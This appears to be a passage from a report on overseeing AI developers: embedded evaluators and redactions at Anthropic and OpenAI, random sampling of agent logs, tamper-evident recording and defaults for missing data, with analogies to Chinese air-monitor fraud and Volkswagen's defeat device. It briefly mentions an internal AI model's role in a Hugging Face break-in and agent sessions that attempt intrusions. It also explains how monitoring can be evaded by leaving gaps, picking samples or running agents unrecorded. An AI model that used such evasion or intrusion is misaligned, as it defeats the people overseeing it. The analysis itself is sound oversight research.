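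Transluce's agreement leaves a wider gap than the others between what the evaluator learns and what the public learns. Its staff will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish any results about such models. Much of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from a model of this kind, so the public will get no results on the models that prompted much of the concern. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on a warning that the public never sees, but it is part of OpenAI's governance.

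### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what an evaluator can learn and pass on under such terms. METR examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, models may become dangerous faster than overseers can respond.

The information Anthropic gave METR included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

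*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more than METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Released models are a selected sample, because a company decides which models to release and when. Someone who looked only at those could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. The internal records of newer, unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that were never released on the same timeline as the others.

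Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, a 1.9-fold speedup would mean it now rose by 19.

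| Basis for the estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Different assumptions about the index and its tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

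The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how task difficulty varies. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. AP (2026) reported simply that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

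METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. By that estimate, if the pace had exactly doubled, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

Employees reported much larger gains, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it could still be consistent with overall progress only doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that progress depends not only on researchers' labour but also on computing power to train models and test ideas. Under simple assumptions, she calculates that labour might have to become four to nine times as productive to double the pace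 of overall progress at first, and perhaps ten times as productive to sustain that pace as new ideas become harder to find.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already written in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic also wrote in the report that it was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

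The private version, which METR read, was less certain that the factor was below two. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

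The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters here because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at a factor of two. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and if it is plausible that AI caused the increase.

The public sentence accurately stated the company's best guess. If Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, it must have put the chance of the true figure exceeding two at less than 50%. But overseers needed to know how close the company was to the threshold. A company that reports "below the limit" when its estimate is 1.97, as it would at 1.2, withholds the most useful part of the result.

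In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version, thinks the company had already passed that threshold.

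The public learned about the two versions because METR, an outsider, had read both. Anthropic could have redacted METR's account of the private version, and it deserves credit for leaving those details in.

### The evidence readers cannot see

Anthropic used its redaction right on other parts of the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

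The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can examine the index and see that it supports anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. According to Cotra, the redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that it also includes the analysis of what might prevent further acceleration, although METR reported that it found no obvious bottleneck.

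To apply the threshold in Anthropic's policy, an outsider can roughly check whether progress has doubled, but has to rely on METR or Anthropic to determine whether AI is responsible. METR acknowledged that readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers' dependence on METR is harder to accept because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Another careful evaluator might have read the same documents differently. If Anthropic had redacted a single clear measurement, readers would only need to trust that METR had copied it correctly, but here they also have to trust how METR weighed the evidence.

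Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Only someone with the same access can repeat METR's assessment. A second evaluator with that access could check METR's interpretation by working from the same records without seeing METR's conclusions first, even if the public saw none of the documents.

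### Publishing a list of the gaps

As a partial remedy, evaluators publish what they asked for, what the company refused and what it redacted, even when they can't publish the information itself. Apollo Research calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot.

In an early example of such disclosure, Lucas Sato of METR posted an online comment listing what was redacted from METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The redactions were details of a checklist of safety assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report. He wrote that none had affected METR's conclusions. For the Anthropic assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Transluce has promised to report what extra access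 it requested from OpenAI, whether OpenAI approved each request and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

If an evaluator's report never mentions internal monitoring, the monitoring may have been fine, the evaluator may have forgotten about it, or the company may have refused to discuss it. A list of the requests the company refused rules out some of these explanations. It may also discourage refusals, because journalists and regulators can ask the company about them. If several evaluators report that a company refused to share the same kind of record, outsiders can see a pattern.

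A list of refusals does not show whether the missing evidence would be favorable or unfavorable to the company. A company can plausibly cite secrecy to refuse almost any request, so readers cannot assume, as the unraveling argument requires, that the withheld evidence is unfavorable.

The list also covers only what the evaluator thought to request. Suppose a company holds 50 relevant records, and the evaluator knows of ten, requests them all and receives eight. The published list shows two refusals, so readers may think that the evaluator saw 80% of the evidence. The evaluator actually saw 16%, but only the company knows that there are 50 records.

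An evaluator may also not make requests it expects the company to refuse. METR never asked to use Anthropic's unreleased models in the autumn assessment, so a list of refusals would not include this lack of access, which readers might consider a significant limit. Evaluators should therefore list what they would have wanted as well as what they requested.

METR says it could not clearly explain some redactions without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove. The evaluator must also judge which redactions deserve a mention. In the pilot with four companies, the companies' redactions removed several interesting supporting details from the published report, and METR judged these not important enough to flag. If reports numbered every redaction and gave its general subject, the evaluator would no longer decide which ones to mention, but the reports would be longer and might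 give competitors a few more clues.

### Secrecy, and whether limited access is worth having

According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. The second reason makes Anthropic's case for redaction stronger than a general appeal to trade secrets, because Amodei had called on the industry to slow down in September and a detailed account of what makes AI research faster would work against that.

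The argument justifies keeping training methods from competitors, but it is a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator or a second evaluator who has no plan to build a rival model. It also doesn't justify leaving "roughly two" out of the August report, since competitors would learn very little from a more candid summary of the uncertainty.

OpenAI has practical reasons for its narrower terms. Each additional person with access to unreleased models and training data could leak them, and OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest before admitting them. Those are reasonable grounds for an approval right, but a company could also use it to keep out an evaluator who asks awkward questions. Requiring the company to publish how many people it rejected, with a general reason for each, would make such misuse easier to spot.

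The evaluators accept these limits because they think partial access is much better than none. METR called the pilot with four companies and the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation excellent steps forward, but warned readers not to mistake either for robust accountability. METR also considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive technical details. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the Anthropic assessment, but accepts them if they were necessary to get it.

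The commentator SE Gyges takes the opposite view in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written soon after Amodei's pledge. Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough and has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Refusing companies' money does not remove such ties. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if its staff had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

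METR has published criticism despite its ties. In May METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected to the quality of the argument and said a staff survey had too small a sample and overly coarse questions. For an updated review of that report, METR saw an internal Anthropic review and some monitoring results. It had also seen five passages missing from the public version during its earlier work. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have used its access this way. But readers cannot tell from published criticism how much harsher it would have been without the ties, and METR has admitted leaving out some unflattering claims.

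The complaint about staffing is plausible. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and they do their own research as well as assess several companies. Six people at Anthropic can investigate a few questions closely but cannot watch a whole company. The leading developers could not easily pay for more evaluators without creating another form of dependence.

The hardest argument to answer is that embedded evaluators lack legal authority. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot send its supervisors away, because their powers come from the law. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and if Anthropic ended that agreement, METR could publicise the fact but could not insist on staying.

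METR's work shows how much evaluators depend on developers' cooperation. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations by METR since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The three without company involvement all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Without a company's permission, METR has no comparable way to examine a closed model before its release or how the company uses it internally.

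The dispute is partly about what these agreements are for. METR's work at Anthropic was clearly useful as a source of information, because it changed what outsiders knew about an important question. But it would be a mistake to rely only on these agreements to guard against a developer with something serious to hide, which could refuse the request, redact the answer or decline to take part.

Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full assessment from Anthropic. If legislators kept it confidential, they could check whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

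## Random checks, automatic recording and penalties for gaps

Embedded evaluators see more than earlier outsiders did, but the developer can still decline a request or redact the answer. An overseer with enough authority can instead change the rules for collecting data so that the overseen party has fewer choices. It can choose what to check at random, require instruments that record and report automatically, or count missing data against whoever failed to supply it. The table shows how each rule affects the five choices a factory owner may have.

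| Choice | Random checks | Automatic recording | Penalties for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Leave it | Leaves it | Leave it |
| Where | Remove it, if the list of sites is complete | Leaves it | Leave it |
| When | Remove it, if nobody gives notice | Removes it | Leave it, unless a schedule says when readings are due |
| Whether to leave a gap | Leave it | Makes gaps visible but doesn't prevent them | Remove the benefit |
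| Which results to pass on | Remove it, if the overseer takes the readings | Removes it, if data goes straight to the overseer | Treat a withheld result as a gap |

### How many random checks are enough

If a share p of cases is bad, one random check misses them with probability 1 − p, and k checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one bad case is therefore

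1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of a company's agent sessions involve misconduct, checking 300 sessions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If the company picks the 300 sessions, it can easily pick clean ones.

| Share of bad cases | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 17 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 46,000 |

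The total number of sessions hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion sessions as for a hundred thousand. In a small group, random checks do slightly better than the formula suggests, because nobody checks the same case twice. For four draws from the ten sites, the formula gives 76% and the true chance is 83%. The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every bad case. If reviewers overlook half of the misconduct in front of them, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one case.

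Random checks that find no misconduct also help, because they lower the upper limit on how common it could be. In the earlier example of a million agent sessions, the company left 100,000 unlogged, so the true misconduct rate could be as high as 10.09%. Suppose an outsider had recorded a random 300 of those 100,000 and found no misconduct. A misconduct rate above 1% among the unlogged sessions would then be unlikely, and the upper limit for all sessions would fall to about 0.19%.

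### How often to inspect

Random checks can also deter violations. Since the 1960s, when the American government commissioned research on arms control inspections, game theorists have studied how often an inspector needs to check. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket inspections on Munich's public transport as a simple example. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the operator €1. Each cell of the table gives the operator's payoff in euros, then the passenger's.

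| | Passenger pays | Passenger rides free |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks | 2, −3 | 59, −60 |
| Operator doesn't check | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

Let q be the chance of a check. A ticket costs the passenger €3, and riding without one costs €60q on average. The two costs are equal when q is 3/60, or 5%. If the operator checks more often than that, a passenger who cares only about money buys a ticket.

As with dishonest auditors, the chance of being caught times the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating. If the fine were €6, the operator would have to check half of all trips, and if it were below €3, no amount of checking would be enough. If inspectors recognised only half of the free riders they checked, they would have to check twice as often.

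Once everyone pays, the operator is tempted to stop checking, because checks cost money and bring in no fines, but then passengers would stop paying. If neither side can commit itself, in equilibrium the operator checks 5% of the time and passengers ride free on one trip in 60. The operator can avoid this by announcing a rate slightly above 5% and keeping to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call leadership. The operator's average payoff is about €2.95 per trip either way, but under leadership passengers no longer have a reason to ride free. This is a minor benefit on a tram, but it matters much more where violations can injure people.

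### Who makes the draw

The overseer should announce the rate of inspection but keep the result of each random draw secret. Munich's fare inspectors checked at about the model's recommended rate, yet they collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised them in time. Factory managers have the same advantage if they know the date of a visit, as those in Gujarat did for their audits but not for the surprise back-checks.

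The overseen party should not make the draw, even with a fair lottery machine. In the ten-site example, one draw in six contains no bad site. A company that ran the lottery itself could repeat it until it got such a draw, which would take six attempts on average, and then report only that draw to the overseer.

When the checks cover records, the company has to hand over or seal the complete set before anyone draws a sample, because otherwise it can alter the records that are selected. The overseer can then draw the sample using random numbers from a public source that neither side can influence, which also protects the company from an inspector with a grudge.

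### Rare harms

The obvious objection to random checks is that they waste effort when harms are rare. Suppose 100 of a million agent sessions involve a serious attempt to break into another computer. An automated filter flags 10,000 suspicious sessions, including 80 of those 100. Another problem, which nobody has thought of, affects 2% of the sessions the filter doesn't flag. Reviewers have time to check 500 sessions.

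| How reviewers choose the 500 | Chance of finding a break-in attempt | Chance of finding the unfamiliar problem |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 5% | Over 99% |
| All from the flagged sessions | 98% | 0% |
| 400 flagged, 100 at random from the rest | 96% | 87% |

The objection is right that purely random checks would almost certainly miss the break-in attempts. But replacing a fifth of the targeted reviews with random ones lowers detection of those attempts by only two percentage points, and it gives reviewers a good chance of finding what the filter misses. Random checks also deter people who have learned what the filter looks for. The mix should depend on the stakes. Avenhaus notes that in arms-control models, inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable.

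*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar mix for checking whether people at AI companies still understand the research that AI does for them. Auditors would select some pieces of work because automated measures suggest that no human reviewed them properly, and others at random, so that the results are comparable over time. Seventeen random audits every three months would have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure if 25% of the work failed. At lower failure rates, auditors would depend more on the automated measures.

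### Random draws from AI training

Researchers have tried random draws on AI training at a small scale. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one scientist trains a model and another checks the run. The trainer saves checkpoints and, after each pass through the data, publishes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkpoints. The system then draws segments of the training at random, using a number that did not exist when the trainer published the hash. The checker reruns those segments and should get the results the trainer reported, apart from tiny rounding differences.

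If a trainer fabricated 10% of the segments, rerunning 29 randomly chosen segments would expose at least one fabrication with 95% probability, and the measured detection rates roughly matched the formula. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fabrication from the trainer's submitted statistics, but none of their methods could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that replayed genuine statistics, so the checker had to repeat some of the work.

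The test models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas large language models have billions. Each spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the checker trained another model for comparison. An overseer could hardly do that for a leading developer's largest models. The system also rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs.

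*ReplayAudit* (2026) uses the same order, sealing the records before drawing the sample, to check fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that a customer has bought from a provider. For a related scheme, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calculates that if a provider corrupts a tenth of 1,000 blocks of computation, checking 1% of the blocks exposes it about 65% of the time. Three independent rounds would raise the chance to 96%.

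These systems check whether the recorded training took place as described. They cannot show that the developer submitted a record of every training run, or that the resulting model is safe.

Random sampling of AI agents' logs by an outside overseer is still only a proposal. A developer could seal each day's log, and the overseer could choose sessions from it the next morning. The sample would have to cover the developer's own use of its agents as well as its customers' sessions, because otherwise the developer could hide misconduct in its internal sessions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, because a violator who wants to stay hidden will choose that part.

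### China's automated stations

Automatic recording removes a different set of choices, those about which readings to submit and what numbers to report. Before China automated its air-quality stations, local environment bureaus collected the readings and submitted them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours and days, or report a lower number. After automation, the stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, and the public could see hourly figures online.

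In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported levels of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, at 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the exact date each city switched to automatic monitoring. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation, and stayed higher, so the old reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution.

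Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The PM10 instruments had not changed either, because the government connected the existing ones to the new system. When Greenstone and colleagues estimated the jump in reported PM10 separately for 74 cities, it was statistically significant in 33, and it exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 of those. Underreporting tended to be worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air.

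The study cannot separate the effect of live reporting from that of stricter rules on missing data, which took effect at the same time. A station's annual average had required readings from only 60 days, so a bureau could leave out five-sixths of the year without breaking the rule. The new rules required 324 days. The study also does not show how much of the underreporting came from leaving out bad days and how much from reporting false numbers.

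Misleading data had probably affected residents' decisions. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation, although the government was also publicising air pollution more at the time.

### Cotton in the samplers

After automation, local officials still controlled the air around the instruments. In the Xi'an case, people interfered with the samplers simply by stuffing cotton into them. According to the case summary from InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, one of the defendants took a station's key when the station moved to a university roof in 2016, and memorised the password to its monitors. Others later deleted surveillance footage.

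The national monitoring centre caught them because it could compare stations. On the evening of 5 March, the station's PM10 reading fell by 41% in three hours while the average at nearby stations rose by 14%. A court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

Comparing stations works less well when someone tampers with all of them. Shine's *North China city criticized for environmental offenses* reports nearly 100 instances of tampering at Linfen's six stations between April 2017 and March 2018. China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* reports that the head of the city's environment bureau had asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. Those who did the tampering were promised 3,000 yuan a month, along with masks and hats to hide their identities.

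Other officials sprayed water near air monitoring stations. Caixin Global's *Officials blasted for literally watering down bad air data* (2018) reports that after cases in Jiangxi and Henan provinces, the environment ministry admitted it lacked effective punishments. A national code that took effect in August 2026 explicitly bans interfering with sampling. A month later, the environment minister still described fraud by monitoring agencies as a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

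Automation was still a large improvement. Before it, someone at a desk could simply leave out a bad day. Tampering with an automated station took keys, accomplices and repeated visits, any of which could lead to a prosecution.

### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

The AI equivalent is software that records each action of an agent as it happens. Such a log can be made tamper-evident by putting a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that deleting or changing an entry later breaks the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a working system that does this and also posts hashes to a public blockchain so that outsiders can check them. But the paper lists completeness as an explicit "non-goal", meaning that the system protects the events it records but does not guarantee that every event reaches it. If a developer runs an agent without the recorder, the chain stays unbroken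 but contains nothing about that agent.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. For one such email, the agent's own log shows that a user clicked to confirm. The mail server shows that the email was sent, but the separate system that issues permissions has no approval for it. If that system's records are complete for the period, this one email refutes the claim, even if many other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor would need to know that the records include every such email, which the agent's own log cannot establish.

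A developer could get closer to the Chinese system by sending an overseer the hash of each log entry within minutes. The contents would stay private, but the developer could no longer leave out a bad day's entries after seeing them. The overseer would also notice if the hashes stopped arriving, though it would then have to decide what the gap meant.

### Three ways to treat a gap

An overseer can ignore missing data, estimate it from similar cases or assume the worst. As before, let c be the coverage, M the average of the measured cases and U the true average of the missing ones. If the overseer fills each gap with a value V, the error in its estimate is

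error = (1 − c) × (V − U)

Ignoring the gap is the same as setting V equal to M. The overseen party benefits from a gap whenever V is lower than U, so the rule for choosing V determines whether that party gains by switching off the monitor.

In the earlier air monitor example, pollution was at 10 micrograms on 80 days of the quarter and 60 on the other ten, so the true average was 15.6, above the limit of 15. Suppose neighbouring monitors read 50 on the ten bad days and 10 on the others, and the worst-case rule fills each gap with 100.

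| Rule | Recorded average if the ten bad days are missing | Recorded average if ten clean days are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gap | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| Estimate from neighbours | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Assume the worst | 20.0 | 25.6 |

Ignoring the gap rewards an agency that switches off its monitor on bad days, while residents breathe the dirty air. Assuming the worst about missing days removes that reward, but if a monitor accidentally fails on ten clean days, the agency's air appears more than 50% dirtier than it is. Filling the gap with neighbouring readings treats accidental failures fairly and removes most of the reward, though in this example the county would still pass.

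Estimates based on neighbouring monitors can be fairly accurate. Mu and colleagues made such estimates for American monitors, giving the closest neighbours the most weight, and these explained 81% of the variation in the real readings. But most of the missing readings had no neighbouring monitor close enough to use. The same agency may also run the neighbouring monitor and have the same reason to switch it off. Mu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the estimates to trigger an investigation, which requires less accuracy than deciding whether a county has broken the law.

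### The rule for power-plant chimneys

American power plants have worked under a graduated version of the worst-case rule for years. Most plants that burn fossil fuel must measure the gases in their chimneys continuously, and federal rules specify what they must report when an instrument fails. The table gives the rules for sulphur dioxide from *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

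| Share of hours with valid data | What the plant reports for a missing hour |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | For gaps of up to 24 hours, the average of the hours just before and after. For longer gaps, that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | The same, but the lenient rule covers only eight hours and the 95th percentile replaces the 90th |
| 80% to 90% | The highest reading in the last 720 valid hours |
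| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could potentially produce |

A plant with a rare, short breakdown therefore loses almost nothing, while one with frequent gaps has to report pollution it may never have emitted and needs tradable permits to cover it, which cost money. From 2015 to 2019 the plants measured 99.4% of their operating hours, and EPA (2021) says the rule gives them an incentive to keep gaps small. City air monitors, whose gaps the agency ignores, need only 75% coverage. The comparison does not prove that the rule made the difference, since the two networks also use different equipment and serve different purposes.

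The leniency leaves some room for abuse. A plant with at least 95% valid data could switch off its monitor during a ten-hour spike and fill the gap with the normal levels from before and after. The 5% that can be missing amounts to 438 hours over a year of continuous operation. An overseer could limit this abuse by checking whether short gaps tend to coincide with signs of high emissions, such as a fault in the pollution controls.

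### When an AI developer refuses access

For AI, penalties for gaps are still a proposal. Some evaluators publish lists of refused requests, which show where the gaps are but not what to assume about them. Zhao suggests calling a claim "undecidable" when a required record is missing, and naming the record. The effect of that label depends on who has to prove what. If a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, an undecidable claim stops the release. If a regulator must prove a violation, the developer benefits from the missing record, much as American counties with too little air data escape the consequences of failing.

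A default finding would settle in advance what the overseer concludes when data is missing. Suppose a developer refuses to let an evaluator test whether its model can help with cyberattacks. The overseer could assume that the model is as capable as the best similar models it has tested. That would underestimate a model that is far ahead of the others, which is when the test matters most. Or the overseer could treat the model as dangerous and require the strictest safeguards until the developer allows the test.

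The same approach could apply to agent logs. Suppose a rule limited misconduct to 1% of sessions and counted every unlogged session as misconduct. The company with a million sessions, which had misconduct in 0.1% of its logged sessions, would have to log about 99.1% of all sessions to comply. A graduated rule could assume that the misconduct rate during a brief server failure was the same as in the surrounding hours, and count all unlogged sessions as misconduct only when gaps were long or frequent. Customers with zero-retention contracts would need separate treatment, such as automated filters that report only totals.

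Refusals are deliberate, so they deserve less leniency than breakdowns, but some are justified. An overseer that could demand anything and penalise refusal could also make any developer look dangerous. The default should therefore apply only to tests and records that the overseer listed beforehand, and the developer should be able to offer other evidence. The chimney rules similarly let a plant report a lower figure than the worst case if it can show that its pollution controls were working during a gap. A developer that will not show its training data to one evaluator could let another inspect it under stricter secrecy.

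## Sources the overseen party does not control

A penalty for missing data works only if the overseer knows that something is missing. A company that omits a factory from its list of sites, or never mentions a model, leaves no visible gap in the data. To find such omissions, the overseer needs a second source that measures the same conduct and that the overseen party cannot place, schedule or switch off.

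A second source doesn't have to be precise. In the ten-site example, the company accurately measures four clean sites and reports an average of 30 units, but the true average across all ten is 45. Suppose an outsider measures all ten sites with a crude instrument that is typically off by 10 units. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the average of the ten readings is typically off by only about 3 units (10 divided by √10). The outsider would almost always get an average well above 30, even though the individual readings are far less accurate than the company's.

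A second source loses some of its independence when someone calibrates it against the overseen party's data. If the outsider's crude instrument reads 20% too high at every site, averaging does not remove the error, and the outsider gets an average of 54 instead of the true 45. At the four sites that both parties measured, the instrument reads 36 where the company reported 30, so the outsider can divide by 1.2 and recover 45. But this correction relies on the company's four readings. If the company had falsely reported 24 at those sites, the outsider would divide by 1.5 and get 36, which is under the legal limit of 40.

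### What satellites can and cannot show

Satellites are the clearest example of a second source, because no mayor or factory manager can move them. For fine particles, however, a satellite measures how much sunlight the whole column of air scatters or absorbs, from the ground to the top of the atmosphere, not how dirty the air is where people breathe it. If weather traps a given amount of smoke in the lowest 500 metres instead of the lowest 1,000, the air at ground level is twice as dirty, but the satellite reading hardly changes. Humidity also affects the reading, because particles swell in damp air and block more sunlight.

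Researchers use weather data and, usually, readings from ground monitors to convert satellite readings into ground-level estimates. If the monitors are badly sited, some of the resulting errors can therefore carry over into those estimates.

Clouds hide the ground, and many of the satellites pass over a place only once a day, at about the same hour. A plant that emits mostly at night could go undetected. An American instrument called TEMPO, in orbit since 2023, measures some gases over North America every hour, but only in daylight. A single reading also covers an area up to several kilometres across, which is too large to distinguish a monitor's street from the next one.

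Satellite data are better for comparing one period with another, as in the American and Chinese studies, than for determining whether a town has broken a limit, because steady errors largely cancel out in comparisons.

### Volkswagen on the road

Regulators used to test a new car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds at a set temperature. Using the same sequence for every car made the results comparable, but it also meant that manufacturers knew exactly what the test would involve.

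Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA, the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it reduced them and emitted far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, expected diesel cars sold in America to be cleaner than European ones because American limits were stricter. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure them on real roads. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and published their results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, was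 generally at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads.

The BMW showed that a diesel could stay close to the limit in ordinary driving. The two Volkswagens also met the limit when tested on rollers at California's air regulator, so broken parts were an unlikely explanation. But tests of three cars could not show how many others had the problem, or whether anyone had intended it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update.

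California's engineers then tested updated cars, varied the standard test sequence and still found too much NOx. The regulators told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. The EPA said that about 480,000 American cars were affected and that they emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that some 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The university's tests gave the regulators a reason to investigate, but Volkswagen confessed because the regulators could keep its new cars off the market.

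European authorities had similar evidence by 2011, when the European Commission's research centre reported that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than the limits allowed. Road tests became a binding part of approval for new models only in September 2017, and for all new cars two years later. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. This fell to 1.43 times for new models from 2020.

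The road-test rules seem to have worked fairly well for NOx. The German motoring club ADAC reported in 2019 that diesels approved under them emitted about three-quarters less NOx than earlier diesels, although the laboratory limit was the same for both. Some of that reduction might have happened anyway, since the scandal had made dirty diesels hard to sell.

The European road test is still not quite a second source, because the manufacturer arranges it and knows when it takes place. The route also has to meet published conditions, and driving in temperatures above 35°C or at altitudes above 1,300 metres doesn't count. However, the test is much harder to recognise than one on rollers. Since September 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on the market, which is closer to what the university did, and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

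### Declared and undeclared sites

Nuclear inspectors learned in 1991 that an accurate check of known sites can reveal little. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors counted the material a country declared at the sites it declared. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information to justify one.

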